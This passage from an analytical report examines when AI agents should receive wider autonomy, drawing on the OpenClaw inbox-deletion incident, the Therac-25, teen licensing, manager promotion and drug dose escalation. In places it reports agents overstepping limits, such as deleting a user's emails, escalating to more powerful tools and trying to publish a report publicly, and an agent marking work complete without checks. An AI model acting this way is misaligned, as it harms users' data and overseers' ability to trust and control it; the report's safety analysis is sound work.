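Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports her explanation that the real inbox was so large it triggered compaction, the context compression described in the previous section, and that the summary left out her instruction. She called it a "rookie mistake" and said weeks of success in the test inbox had made her overconfident.

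Much of this rests on Yue's account alone. The screenshot confirms the commands, her messages and the times, but not the weeks of good results or the claim that compression made the agent stop waiting for approval. Yue also said that before the incident she had deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but did not know whether she had missed one. Such an instruction would presumably have been there during the weeks of testing too, so it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, but it might have encouraged the agent to go ahead once the rule was gone. Her account is plausible, since Chen's experiments produced the same kind of failure by compressing a history, but confirming it would require the full session log.

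Accounts of the damage also differ. Goldman reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while Wang and colleagues report that it irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails. But one command in the screenshot was to *trash* everything from before 15 February that was not on a list of messages to keep, so some messages may have been recoverable.

If Yue is right about the cause, the test inbox was too small to trigger compression, so the agent's record didn't cover the situation that mattered. A year of testing in that inbox would have been no more useful than a week. The agent also evidently could delete mail as soon as it got access to the real inbox, and only one sentence in its context kept it from doing so.

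### Which smaller step would have exposed the fault?

Moving to the real inbox changed the number of messages, their content and the value of what Yue could lose all at once, though she could have changed each separately.

| Smaller step | Would it have exposed the lost instruction? | What was at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Give the agent a few dozen real messages | Probably not, because the history would stay short | Those messages |
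| Fill the test inbox with thousands of copied messages | Probably | Nothing irreplaceable |
| Give the agent the whole real inbox, but let it only read | Probably, as a failed attempt to delete | No messages |
| Give it the whole real inbox after making a backup | Probably, as it did in reality | Time spent restoring messages |

Many cautious people would try the first step, but it is the least informative. If each batch began a fresh session, the user could work through the whole inbox without discovering the fault. This would work well for tidying the inbox, but the record would provide no evidence about a longer session.

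Filling the test inbox would have been a good test of size alone. But a user would think of that test only if they already suspected that size mattered, and the right test is easy to choose once the fault is known.

Read-only access doesn't depend on that kind of foresight. Yue wanted only suggestions, and Gmail lets software read mail without being able to change it. Any attempt to delete mail would have failed and left an error in the log, whatever caused it. The restricted login would have to be the only one the agent could reach, since agents in the experiments by Yang and colleagues often turned to more powerful tools after an error. Anthropic describes a similar case among its own staff. After Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, it tried to publish the report on a public site, but auto mode blocked it.

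Yue could also have practised stopping the agent. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director*, readers told her that OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop". Her messages included other words, as in "STOP OPENCLAW". If the readers were right, she might have learned which message worked from a minute's practice in the test inbox.

### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine made by the Canadian company AECL. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, some of them fatal. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the accidents from official documents, internal memos and lawsuits.

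The company had earlier helped to build the Therac-6 and the Therac-20, which were older machines with a computer added. Leveson and Turner explain that the computer was only a convenience in both machines. The hardware could work without it and kept its standard *interlocks*, devices that prevent a machine from operating in a dangerous state. According to *The Therac-25 Incidents*, the safety of the Therac-25 depended almost entirely on its software, yet the first safety analysis left the software out.

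One fault in the Therac-25 appeared when an operator chose X-rays by mistake and then switched to electrons. If the operator made the change within the eight seconds the machine took to set up, its turntable could end up in the wrong position. The engineering magazine Create Digital describes how a physicist named Hager traced the same fault to the Therac-20, where it tripped a fuse and did no harm. The Therac-25 had no such fuse. Leveson and Turner link this fault to the deaths of patients in Tyler, Texas.

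The good record of the Therac-20 therefore reflected its software and interlocks together, and such a record can reveal little about the software alone. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the interlocks stop 999 of every 1,000 overdoses the software would cause, and that the machine has given 100,000 treatments without an overdose. The 95% upper bound on the overdose rate is then about 3 in 100,000. Since the interlocks let through only one error in 1,000, this is compatible with software that would cause an overdose in as many as 3% of treatments if the interlocks were removed.

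Counting tripped fuses would have been far more informative than counting injured patients, because at an error rate of 3%, the fuses would have tripped about 3,000 times in those 100,000 treatments. But some protections leave nothing to count. By Yue's account, the small size of her test inbox protected her instruction, and no log would have recorded this.

Leveson and Turner criticise the common assumption that reused software must be safe because people have already used it extensively. They argue that safety is a quality of the system in which the software runs, not of the software itself.

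The accidents also show how a record can look good because nobody recognises the failures in it. When the first reports came in, the manufacturer could not reproduce the accidents, assumed that hardware was to blame, made small changes and declared the machine far safer. In September 1985, the Therac-25 in Yakima, Washington, was modified in response to an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario. That December, a Yakima patient developed striped reddening of the skin after treatment. Leveson and Turner report that her treatment continued and that nobody acknowledged the malfunction until later accidents were understood. Anyone widening the machine's use in stages would have counted those treatments as successes.

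The parallel with promotion is imperfect because the Therac-25 was a new machine, not a Therac-20 with its interlocks removed, so more than the safeguards changed. It is also unclear how much the earlier software's record influenced the design. There was never an official investigation, and Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that only partial information exists about how the company developed and managed the software.

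### No count of promotions that went well

Case reports can show that a disaster happened despite an agent's good record, and sometimes why, but not how often this happens, because nobody reports the times an agent was given more autonomy and nothing went wrong. The 44 incidents of overextended authority would be alarming out of 1,000 grants of authority but negligible out of 100 million.

The true number of promotions is probably large. If a quarter of sessions started with permission checks off, a sample as large as Anthropic's 400,000 would include 100,000 such sessions. Anthropic also estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions through its developer interface were irreversible, so most promotions probably end without a newsworthy failure. But the incident databases miss failures that companies keep to themselves or never notice, and news outlets will not report a small error that a coding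 agent introduces unnoticed.

A long run of success before a failure is not by itself a sign that anything changed. An agent that fails at random on one task in 600 will complete 599 tasks, on average, before its first failure. Its user may well feel misled by the record, although the failure rate never changed. The Therac-25 is a better example because one can point to the missing interlock. The inbox deletion is a good example only if Yue's explanation is correct.

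To find out whether promotion raises the failure rate, researchers would need data on both failures and non-failures, among promoted agents and among agents that kept their old limits. Incident databases cover only the failures, and cover them poorly. Wang and colleagues point out that neither of their two sources records how much autonomy the agent had, how many actions it took after the last human input, or whether anyone could undo the result. Adding these details would make the reports more useful, but they would still leave out promotions that were not followed by a failure. The companies whose software stores the permission settings are best placed to count those promotions, and Anthropic already tracks how the settings change as its users gain experience.

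## Studies of people and medicines: new drivers, promoted managers and rising doses

Nobody has yet measured what happens when a good record leads to wider scope for AI agents, but researchers have measured roughly the same thing for people and medicines. They have followed teenagers from supervised driving to driving alone, salespeople from selling to managing, and drug trials from low doses to higher ones.

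### Teenagers who start to drive alone

Pnina Gershon and colleagues put cameras and sensors in the cars of 90 teenagers in Virginia and recorded them from their first weeks as learners until the end of their first year of driving alone. They also recorded 131 parents driving the same cars. NICHD's *Teen crash risk highest during first three months after getting driver’s license*, a release from the US government institute that led the study, reports that teenagers were eight times as likely to have a crash or near miss in their first three months with a licence as in their last three months on a learner's permit. They were also four times as likely to drive riskily, for example by braking suddenly or turning hard. As learners, they had driven about as safely as the adults.

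A teenager doesn't change much in three months, so this comes fairly close to comparing the same agent before and after a promotion. But the parent in the passenger seat could point out hazards, gave the teenager a reason to behave well, and often decided where and when the teenager drove. The study can't fully separate these effects, but harder driving conditions probably don't explain most of the increase in risky driving. Teenagers drove more riskily by day and on dry roads than at night and on wet ones, which suggests that they took risks when they felt safe.

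Supervision also hid a difference between boys and girls. They had similar rates of risky driving as learners, but boys had a higher rate once they drove alone. The supervised records therefore would not have shown which group needed closer watching.

The learners' rate of crashes and near misses was "similar" to the adults' only in the sense that the study could not rule out equal rates. The learners' rate was an estimated 67% higher, with a 95% interval from 2% lower to 182% higher. It still jumped when they began driving alone, to about six and a half times the adult rate over the first year. NICHD also states that the rate did not decline over that year, which is hard to reconcile with a headline saying that risk is highest in the first three months. Presumably any decline was too small to distinguish from chance.

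### Which parts of a learner's record predicted crashes?

*Learner Driver Experience and Teenagers' Crash Risk* (Ehsani, Gershon and colleagues, 2020) used the same Virginia recordings to examine whether anything in the learner period predicted crashes in the following year. Of the 82 teenagers who completed the study, 28 had a crash that damaged property or was serious enough to report to the police, and they had 49 such crashes in total.

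Their figures also allow a rough check on the eightfold increase. The teenagers had 9 crashes in about 113,000 miles as learners and 49 in about 380,000 miles driving alone, which is only 1.6 times as many per mile. Nine crashes are too few for a precise comparison, and the later count leaves out minor crashes that the earlier one may include. Still, the eightfold figure evidently depends a good deal on near misses and on the choice of months.

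The amount of practice, in miles or hours, had no clear relationship with later crashes. What happened during practice was more informative:

| Measure from the learner period | Difference between drivers | Crash rate in the first year alone |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt manoeuvres | 9.24 more per 1,000 miles | 19% higher |
| Score for sensation-seeking, from a questionnaire | 0.75 points higher | 66% higher |
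| Regularity of practice | 23 percentage points more of the days on the permit | 39% lower |
| Errors of vehicle control in the first ten hours | 6.48 more | 54% lower |

A parent who only counted early errors would have worried about the wrong teenagers. Ehsani and colleagues suggest that mistakes made under supervision teach people to drive more safely. That explanation would not apply to an AI agent that doesn't learn from its mistakes, so people should not take an agent's early errors as a good sign. The finding about abrupt manoeuvres is easier to apply to agents, and adds a reason to log their blocked attempts and heavily edited drafts.

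The researchers tested 24 possible predictors on a small group, and 11 drivers accounted for all the repeat crashes, so some of these associations may be due to chance.

### Does graduated licensing remove risk or postpone it?

*Graduated driver licensing* widens what young drivers are allowed to do in stages. In the United States, a new driver under 18 first drives with an adult, then drives alone with restrictions on night driving, carrying several young passengers, or both, and finally gets a full licence.

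The State of Connecticut's *Journal of the American Medical Association Issues Report on 16-to-19-Year-Old Drivers* (2011) reproduces the abstract of the best-known evaluation, by Masten, Foss and Marshall. They used data on fatal crashes in all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1986 to 2007, and compared periods when a state had a strong programme, meaning one with both restrictions, to periods when it had none. A ratio below 1 means fewer drivers in fatal crashes under the strong programmes.

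| Age | Drivers in fatal crashes per 100,000 people per year, whole sample | Ratio, strong programme to none | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 28.2 | 0.74 | 0.65–0.84 |
| 17 | 36.9 | 0.91 | 0.83–1.01 |
| 18 | 46.2 | 1.12 | 1.01–1.23 |
| 19 | 44.0 | 1.05 | 0.98–1.13 |
| 16 to 19 | Not given | 0.97 | 0.92–1.03 |

The reduction at 16 is large, but fatal crashes increase at 18, and there is no clear effect over the four years as a whole. MDedge, a medical news site, gives estimated totals for strong and weak programmes combined of 1,348 fewer fatal crashes involving 16-year-olds since 1996 and 1,086 more involving 18-year-olds. On these figures, the increase at 18 offset about four-fifths of the reduction at 16.

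*Graduated licensing laws and fatal crashes of teenage drivers* found that states with laws rated "good" had 30% lower fatal crash rates among 15- to 17-year-olds than states with laws rated "poor". That result is compatible with the one by Masten and colleagues, but because it stops at age 17, it doesn't show what happened when the restrictions ended.

It is unclear why 18-year-olds did worse. Perhaps they had less practice at driving at night or with friends, because the law had kept them from it. Or some teenagers may have avoided the programme. *Driver licensing and reasons for delaying licensure among young adults ages 18-20* notes that most states apply the rules only to people under 18, so teenagers can avoid them by waiting until their eighteenth birthday. Those who wait may be less well prepared. *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers* (Walshe, Romer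 and colleagues, 2022) studied 136,643 people and found that applicants aged 16 and 17, who had to go through staged licensing and training, did better in licence examinations than exempt applicants aged 18 to 24. However, people who apply early may differ in other ways from those who wait.

The rates are also per person, not per mile or per licensed driver. If the rules led 16-year-olds to drive less, fatal crashes at that age would fall without anyone driving better. Because states chose when to adopt their programmes, other changes at the time could also have affected the results.

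For an agent that gains no skill from practice, the more direct concern is that users may avoid a staged process. A user who finds it tedious can switch off the permission checks on the first day, as many users of coding agents already do.

The licensing restrictions also differ from staged widening as defined here because they end at a set age, which is not evidence of safe driving. *Licensing programs reduce deaths among youngest drivers*, from the UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health, notes that they no longer apply to 18-year-olds. If agents all move up on a fixed date and learn nothing in the meantime, the stages can only postpone the harm.

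The later steps also deserve more study. According to the AAA Foundation, researchers have thoroughly described the increase in crashes at the end of the learner period but have paid little attention to the step from a restricted licence to a full one.

### Good salespeople as managers

A new driver does the same task with less supervision, but a salesperson who becomes a manager gets a different task. The promotion is closer to the case of an email assistant whose user puts it in charge of other agents.

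The *Peter principle*, from a satirical 1969 book by Peter and Hull, is that employees rise to their level of incompetence because employers promote people who are good at their current jobs. *Promotions and the Peter Principle* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2019) tested a version of this using data on 38,843 sales workers at 131 American firms between 2005 and 2011. The firms promoted 1,553 of these workers to management.

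A worker with twice the sales of a colleague had a 32% higher chance of promotion in any month. To judge the new managers, the researchers measured how workers' sales changed when they switched managers. They rated a manager as good if people sold more under that manager than under others, so managers got no credit for being assigned a strong team.

Among promoted workers, twice the sales before promotion was associated with 6.1% lower sales by each subordinate afterwards. Past sales were therefore a poor predictor of how well someone would manage, and if anything, better salespeople made worse managers. The estimate just misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, but among managers who took over a team other than their own, it is slightly larger and passes the threshold. Past sales explained less than 2% of the variation in managers' measured performance, although some of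 that variation is noise.

A firm that promotes a weak seller probably has a reason, such as the seller's talent for coaching, so the weak sellers who become managers are not typical weak sellers. To account for this, Benson and colleagues looked at workers who were only just promoted, in months when a firm promoted many people, including some it would have passed over in a quieter month. Among these workers too, the high sellers made worse managers than the low sellers. This suggests that firms were setting a lower bar for their best salespeople.

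The researchers then estimated how each worker would have done as a manager. On average, the teammates whom firms passed over would have done slightly better than the people promoted, and the best candidate on each team would have raised subordinates' sales by about 30%. Besides past sales, firms could also see which workers had shared more of their sales with colleagues. These workers tended to become better managers, but firms did not consistently favour them.

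Firms may have had good reasons to promote their top sellers. Doing so gives other workers a reason to sell more, and a top seller who is passed over may leave. Workers who had outsold a promoted teammate were about 23 percentage points less likely to be at the firm a year later, after allowing for their own sales. Firms also gave sales less weight where managers had larger teams, as one would expect if they knew about the trade-off.

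A user has no such reason to promote an AI agent. Today's agents do not resign when passed over, and most don't need the prospect of promotion to do their work. The user can therefore ignore what the agent deserves and consider only how well it will do in the new role. A different agent with a less impressive record may be the better choice if it has done something closer to the new task.

### When results fall although nothing has changed

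People often do worse after a promotion even if the new job suits them. Lazear (2003), in *The Peter Principle*, explains this as *regression to the mean*. Suppose a worker's result in each period is lasting ability, A, plus a temporary component, ε, which includes luck and measurement error and averages zero. The firm promotes everyone whose result, A + ε, exceeds some standard. Those promoted are likely to have high ability, but also to have been lucky. Their luck in the next period again averages zero, so their results fall.

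In his simplest example, a firm promotes anyone who tosses three heads in a row. One in eight people will pass, and when the firm asks them to do it again with the same coins, seven in eight will fail.

Firms can allow for this. If ability and luck are both normally distributed around zero, with variances V(A) and V(ε), then

expected lasting ability = observed result × V(A) / (V(A) + V(ε)).

When luck and ability have equal variances, half of an unusually good result is luck. In a numerical example of Lazear's, the harder job is worth giving to anyone with an ability of at least 2, but the firm should promote only people whose results exceed about 4. If luck varies only a tenth as much as ability, that standard drops to barely above 2. Even with a well-chosen standard, results fall after promotion, but promoted workers produce more on average than they would have in their old jobs, so the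 fall doesn't show that the promotion was a mistake.

The same thing can happen to AI agents. Suppose a user tests 20 email assistants on 100 tasks each, and all of them have a true success rate of 90%. The best one will score about 95% by luck. The user promotes it, its measured success rate falls to about 90%, and the user blames the promotion. The effect is strongest when a user picks the best of many agents after a short trial. It is much weaker for a single agent with a record of 600 tasks, because luck mostly averages out over that many.

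Lazear also shows how to extend the model to a change of task. ε₁ now stands for a talent that is useful only in the old job, and ε₂ for one that is useful only in the new job. If the two are unrelated, promoted workers again do less well on average than their results suggested, because the firm selected them for a talent they no longer need. The formula is the same, but a longer trial does not solve this problem. It reduces the effect of luck, and Lazear finds that firms should wait longer before promoting when luck matters more. When talents are job-specific, however, the firm learns more precisely how good the worker is at the old job and nothing about ε₂.

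Benson and colleagues argue that regression to the mean cannot explain their results. In the version of Lazear's model that includes luck, the best sellers would still be the best candidates for management, though less outstanding than they had seemed. But Benson and colleagues found that the best sellers made worse managers than other promoted workers.

When a worker does worse after a promotion, it is hard to tell how much of the drop is regression to the mean and how much is due to the promotion, because nobody can both promote a worker and leave that worker in the old job. A user can do both with copies of a software assistant. Suppose an assistant scored 95% in its trial, and the user then promotes one copy and leaves another in the old role. If the copy in the old role now scores 90% and the promoted copy scores 84%, then 5 of the 11 points lost are regression to the mean and the other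 6 are due to the promotion. Each copy would need to be tested on several hundred new tasks of comparable difficulty to tell a 6-point gap from chance.

### How drug trials raise the dose

When researchers first give a new drug to people, they start with a low dose and increase it in steps. *Two randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled, dose-escalation phase 1 studies evaluating BTH1677* describes a typical design. The researchers derived the starting dose from animal tests, then gave single doses of 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 6 milligrams per kilogram of body weight to successive groups of healthy volunteers. In each group, they assigned three volunteers to the drug for every one assigned to a placebo, and followed them all for six days after treatment. A panel reviewed each group's results before allowing the next dose.

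A companion study tested repeated dosing, with seven days of treatment and 23 days of follow-up. Doses began at 1 milligram per kilogram and stopped at 4, although volunteers had received single doses of 6. The researchers thus lowered the dose when they lengthened the treatment. A user could similarly reduce an assistant's spending limit when first letting it work for a week without checking its work.

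The groups are far too small to show that a dose is safe by counting how many people it harms. If three people take a drug without harm, the 95% upper bound on the risk of harm at that dose is 63%. The method relies instead on the assumption that harm grows gradually with the dose, so that mild effects appear before serious ones.

This worked in a trial of a multiple sclerosis treatment, described in *Recombinant T-Cell Receptor Ligand (RTL) for Treatment of Multiple Sclerosis*. After one patient developed chest pain at 6 milligrams, the researchers repeated that dose in a new group, found no problem and continued. At 200 milligrams, two of the three patients who received the drug had significant reactions to the infusion, and the researchers stopped. They then tried 100 milligrams, saw similar reactions in the first patient and stopped again. The reactions were easy to see, and the researchers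 had planned to look for them and had a safety board to advise them.

Staging does not protect people if the first step is already dangerous. In London in 2006, all six volunteers who received an antibody called TGN1412 in its first human trial became severely ill after the first dose. *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development* notes that the researchers had dosed all six at the same time. Treating one person first might have spared the other five. The European Medicines Agency responded in 2007 with a guideline on reducing the risks of first trials in humans.

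### Repeated doses in the BIA 10-2474 trial

In 2016, a healthy volunteer died in a trial of BIA 10-2474 in Rennes, France, a week after going into hospital with neurological symptoms. The drug blocks the enzyme fatty acid amide hydrolase. The danger appeared when volunteers took higher doses repeatedly, and had not appeared in earlier groups. Evidence from outside the trial was also reassuring. According to *The Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry London Meeting 2018*, researchers had already studied other drugs that block the same enzyme in several clinical trials, although nobody had given this one to people before.

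The death occurred in the multiple-dose part of the trial. *Safety of healthy subjects in first-in-human multiple-dose studies*, an analysis of one company's trials between 2006 and 2019, explains that this part needs its own precautions because a drug can accumulate in the body. Accumulation may strengthen the drug's intended action or cause a different one.

A short calculation shows how far accumulation can take a trial beyond its record. If a fraction r of the drug remains in the body after a day, then the amount present just after the nth daily dose d is

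d × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r).

Suppose that 80% of the drug in the body remains after each day and that volunteers have tolerated single doses of up to 50 milligrams. (These numbers are invented and do not describe BIA 10-2474.) A daily dose of 20 milligrams is well below 50, but the body contains 67 milligrams after the fifth dose and 89 after the tenth. Damage can also build up when the drug does not, for instance if each dose injures a few cells that do not recover.

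The number of steps an AI agent takes between checks is analogous to the number of doses. The agent's record may cover each action without covering the whole sequence.

European regulators revised their guideline after reviewing the French case, and the new version came into force in February 2018. The old version concentrated on choosing a safe starting dose for single-dose trials. The new one also covers the first use of repeated doses and trials that combine several stages in one plan. In this report's terms, regulators now treat repeating even a familiar dose as a promotion that needs its own evidence.

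### Scale, warning signs and delay

These cases suggest that small steps help only if the person in charge has a scale on which a smaller step is less dangerous, some sign of trouble before serious harm occurs, and enough time between steps for that sign to appear.

| Case | Was there a usable scale? | Was there an early warning? | Did harm appear in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drivers | Partly. The law can restrict hours and passengers, but the adult is either in the car or not | Yes, near misses and abrupt manoeuvres | Usually at once |
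| Sales managers | No, managing is a different job | Little in the sales figures | Only after months of results |
| Multiple sclerosis drug | Yes, the dose | Yes, reactions to the infusion | Yes |
| BIA 10-2474 | Only partly, because the number of doses mattered as well as their size | None that prevented the death | No |

Warning signs are useful mainly because they are common. In a randomised trial of driver monitoring, *In-Vehicle Feedback With or Without Parent Communication Training and Teenage Driving Behaviors*, teenagers had about 95 risky events, including speeding, per 1,000 miles, while the Virginia drivers had about 0.13 crashes over the same distance. The studies defined their events differently, but risky events were clearly hundreds of times as frequent as crashes, so a parent can learn from them within weeks.

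Someone also has to act on the signs once they are collected. Teenagers who received feedback on their driving had 106.3 risky events per 1,000 miles, no better than the 101.3 in the control group. The rate was lower, at 77.7, only in the group whose parents were also trained in how to talk to them about the feedback. An agent's log of blocked actions is likewise of little use unless someone reads it and delays the agent's promotion when the log is bad.

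Some harms appear only after the period set aside to watch for them. *Phase I multi-center clinical and biomarker study* reports a trial of a cancer drug in 21 patients. During the first 28 days, the researchers watched for harm serious enough to limit the dose and found none. After that period, nine patients had 28 severe or life-threatening medical problems between them. The drug may not have caused most of these, since the patients had cancer and the investigators attributed only about a quarter of all the problems in the trial to the drug. But a decision based on the first 28 days could not have taken any of them into account.

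Delay is especially dangerous when the steps grow quickly. Suppose a user lets the email assistant permanently delete up to one message a day and doubles the limit every week, as long as nothing seems to have gone wrong. If people typically notice a missing message after eight weeks, the weekly reviews before then will find no mistakes. By the time the user discovers the first one, the assistant will have deleted up to 1,785 messages, and its limit will have reached 256 a day.

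The user could wait eight weeks before each increase, but reaching 256 a day would then take more than a year. It would be quicker to shorten the delay before mistakes are noticed. If the assistant only moves messages to the trash, and the user checks a random sample of them every Friday, most kinds of mistake will show up within a week. Mistakes the user cannot recognise during that check, such as deleting a receipt that turns out to matter at tax time, will still take months to appear.

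## Proposed promotion rules and the evidence they ask for

Several groups have published rules for deciding when to promote an AI agent, most of them in 2026. Hardly anyone has tested these rules. One useful way to compare them is by whether their evidence comes from the agent's current work or from the work it would do after promotion.

### Levels of autonomy

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, the user's role shrinks over five levels. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help, a collaborator shares the work, and a consultant gives advice when the agent asks for it. An approver steps in only when a lot is at stake, and an observer just watches. The essay also proposes that an outside body issue certificates so that other developers know how an agent behaves. It does not specify when an agent should move up a level.

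*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for assigning levels to agents at ExxonMobil. Reviewers first assess what an agent is capable of, which sets the highest level it could have. They then choose the level it is allowed, based on how much harm it could do, whether anyone could undo that harm, and who would answer for it. At the second of the five levels, the agent only gives advice. At the third it acts, so its mistakes become actions, and each action must have a person's approval, be reversible or have another safeguard. The paper counts committing code to a repository as reversible, but not sending control commands to a chemical plant.

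This procedure covers the new scope, because it includes assessing what the agent could do with the permission. But it estimates only how bad a mistake would be, so a reviewer still needs another way to estimate how often the agent would make one.

### Promotion when corrections become rare

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) gives exact conditions for promotion and applies them to each of an agent's skills separately. At first the agent only observes a professional. It then writes drafts in a sandbox, where a person reviews all of them. At the next level, its drafts take effect once a person approves them. At the highest level, it acts alone under automatic monitoring, and people step in only for exceptions.

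The main measure is

correction rate = outputs that a person corrected / all outputs in the period.

After the observation stage, each promotion has four conditions:

1. The correction rate is lower than it was three periods earlier.
2. It is no higher than a fixed limit.
3. If a validated automatic scorer is available, a set share of outputs reaches its pass mark.
4. A person explicitly authorises the promotion.

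The system automatically demotes the skill if the correction rate rises above a second limit or the agent's inputs look too unfamiliar.

All of this evidence comes from the agent's old level of autonomy. That is less of a problem than it sounds for the step from approved drafts to independent action, because corrections to the drafts show how many errors the review removed. But the correction rate weights all errors equally, and a wrong price that takes the user a few seconds to fix in a draft may bind the user once the assistant sends it. The harm from the assistant's outputs could grow after promotion even if the outputs stayed the same.

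Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low correction rate may also mean that the reviewer has stopped paying attention. The correction rate is the true error rate multiplied by the share of errors that the reviewer catches. The earlier assistant made errors in 6% of its drafts, and an attentive user produced a correction rate of 5.5%. If the user caught only 17% of the errors, and later 5%, like Anthropic's testers, the correction rate would be 1.0% and then 0.3%. With a limit of 2%, the assistant would meet the first two conditions for promotion because the user had tired, even though its error rate had not changed.

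Weber and Taneja recommend periodic *seeded checks*, in which someone plants known errors to see whether the reviewer finds them. The user can then estimate the true error rate by dividing the correction rate by the share of planted errors caught. If that share is 17%, a correction rate of 1.0% implies an error rate of about 6%. Even with 100 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 9%. The planted errors have to be about as hard to spot as real ones, and the software has to stop any that the reviewer misses from going out.

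The first condition makes sense for their system, which uses each correction to guide later outputs and so should improve. An agent that does not learn can meet it only by luck. If its true correction rate is 5% and each period covers 100 outputs, the chance that one period has a lower correction rate than another is about 43%. Read literally, the condition also bars an agent that needed no corrections three periods ago, because its rate cannot fall below zero.

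Demotion has a related weakness. Once the assistant acts alone, its user reads little and so corrects little, which keeps the correction rate low whatever the assistant does. Demotion then has to rely mostly on the automatic scorer and the check for unfamiliar inputs.

Weber and Taneja's pilot, which did not promote any agents, used 40 to 60 prompts per condition and had an AI judge score the drafts on six qualities. When the requests moved to a new topic, the average score fell only from 0.957 to 0.930, but the score for giving the reader a clear next step fell to 0.770. Switching to a different way of generating drafts restored the average. An average can hide a serious decline in one quality, which is a reason to track several qualities.

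### Waiting longer at the same level

*HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI systems, recommends at least three work cycles before the first promotion, five before the second and eight before the third. It also requires error rates below a limit and no critical errors. The extra cycles all take place at the current level, so they reveal as little about new actions as the extra clean tasks did in the 600-task example, although requiring more evidence for higher levels seems prudent. One condition does concern the next level. The team must confirm that it can carry out and pay for the checking required there, but this is evidence about the team, not the agent.

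*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), which concerns agents that repair computer networks, likewise requires sustained performance above certain thresholds at the current level for promotion. Its demotion rule is more precise. An agent that fails too often on one category of incident loses autonomy for that category only. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) states the general principle that agents should progress from stage to stage by demonstrating reliability, but doesn't specify whether they have to demonstrate it at the old stage or the new one.

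### Proof for each piece of work

Khan and K S (2026) ask for a different kind of evidence in *Soei*. They analysed 45 sessions in which one developer worked with a coding agent. In an estimated 23.4% of the episodes in which the agent edited code, no independent check, such as a test, followed the last edit. The agent marked 322 to-do items as complete after editing, 186 of them with no check in between. An agent's report that it has finished is therefore weak evidence for a promotion.

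The proposed rules set out five levels of autonomy, each with its own requirements for promotion. Before an agent may hand back work without approval of each step, every claim of completion has to be verified or flagged as unverified. Before several agents may build on each other's work, at least 95% of completed items should be verified on a set of test tasks, compared with 42.2% in the sessions studied. Before an agent may merge and deploy code unattended, it needs a signed record of where each piece of software came from, and tests with known correct answers. An agent automatically loses its level if the figures get worse.

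Unlike a correction rate, proof of this kind can keep accumulating after promotion, when nobody is reading the agent's work, so some of it will come from the new scope. The starting figures come only from the old scope, where a person was there at the end of every episode. "Verified" means only that a check ran, and the prototype counts a failed test as proof because it cannot tell whether the check passed. Even a test that passes before deployment does not show what will happen to customers afterwards. Khan and K S list most of these gaps, and the collection of test tasks their higher gates depend on does not exist yet.

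### Singapore's framework

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI is broader and sets no such figures. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that the framework is voluntary and covers every organisation deploying agents in Singapore, though organisations remain legally responsible for what their agents do. The framework advises them to test agents under realistic conditions and deploy them gradually, according to risk. Baker McKenzie (2026) reports that a government update in May 2026 added case studies and covered automation bias and third-party agents.

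Realistic tests can supply evidence about the new scope, but gradual deployment may not. The Star's *Singapore launches framework to safeguard against rogue AI agents* (2026) quotes the minister, Josephine Teo, as saying one should start with uses "that are not very high risk, and build confidence over time". If those uses are low-risk because the work is easy, people will gain confidence mainly about easy work. The agency behind the framework seems aware of this danger. Fintech News Singapore reports that the agency's list of risks includes users trusting a system too much because it has been reliable in the past.

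### Valid evidence that does not apply

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) comes closest to building the objection about promotion into a rule. Evidence counts only if it is both *valid* (authentic and up to date) and *applicable* (its conditions and assumptions match the situation in which someone wants to rely on it). For example, a log of 600 good drafts may be valid but not applicable to deleting messages.

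The promotion rule compares the set of requests that the agent could make before a change with the set it could make afterwards. Writing Q_old and Q_new for these sets,

if Q_new contains any request that is not in Q_old, the agent must pass a promotion test.

The test uses only evidence that applies to the situation after the change. Higher limits, wider access and fewer approvals can all trigger the test. So can an exchange that leaves the agent with fewer permissions, as long as at least one is new. Passing is necessary for promotion but does not guarantee it. The agent may not judge its own evidence.

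The rule might not cover longer tasks. A user who goes from checking on the assistant every day to checking every week has not necessarily permitted any new request. The rule would apply to this change only if the checks were among the recorded conditions of the assistant's authority.

Deciding which evidence applies is harder. Shajari leaves this to a *profile*, a set of definitions written for each domain. His example is simulated trading, which may support claims about an agent's strategy and its compliance with limits, but does not fully support claims about how its orders would move a real market or what happens when a broker's system fails. Whoever writes the profile has to decide how much simulated trading counts towards real trading. A careless writer could declare that evidence from drafting applies to deletion, and the rule would then allow the promotion.

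Shajari tested the system only in simulated trading. In one test, the agent stayed the same while the market moved into conditions that the agent's evaluation had not covered. The system cut its largest permitted order from $10,000 to $1,000 and withdrew the agent's permission to trade live, then restored both when the market returned to normal. In another test, a more tolerant policy still allowed live orders of up to $5,000 after the same loss of evidence, so the evidence alone does not determine how much authority an agent gets. The tests covered withdrawing and restoring authority, but none widened an agent's authority step by step from a low starting level.

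An extra safeguard is a ceiling that no record can raise. Zhang and Zhang let good performance expand an agent's authority only up to a limit that the user fixed in advance, which in their notation is

active authority = proposed authority ∩ ceiling.

Their reason is partly that the agent often produces the evidence itself, through test results and task histories, and then benefits from it. They also point out that competence at a task does not show that an agent can resist malicious instructions. If their other assumptions hold, including that nothing bypasses the software that enforces the ceiling, a badly chosen promotion rule can do no more harm than the ceiling allows.

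### Trying new actions before allowing them

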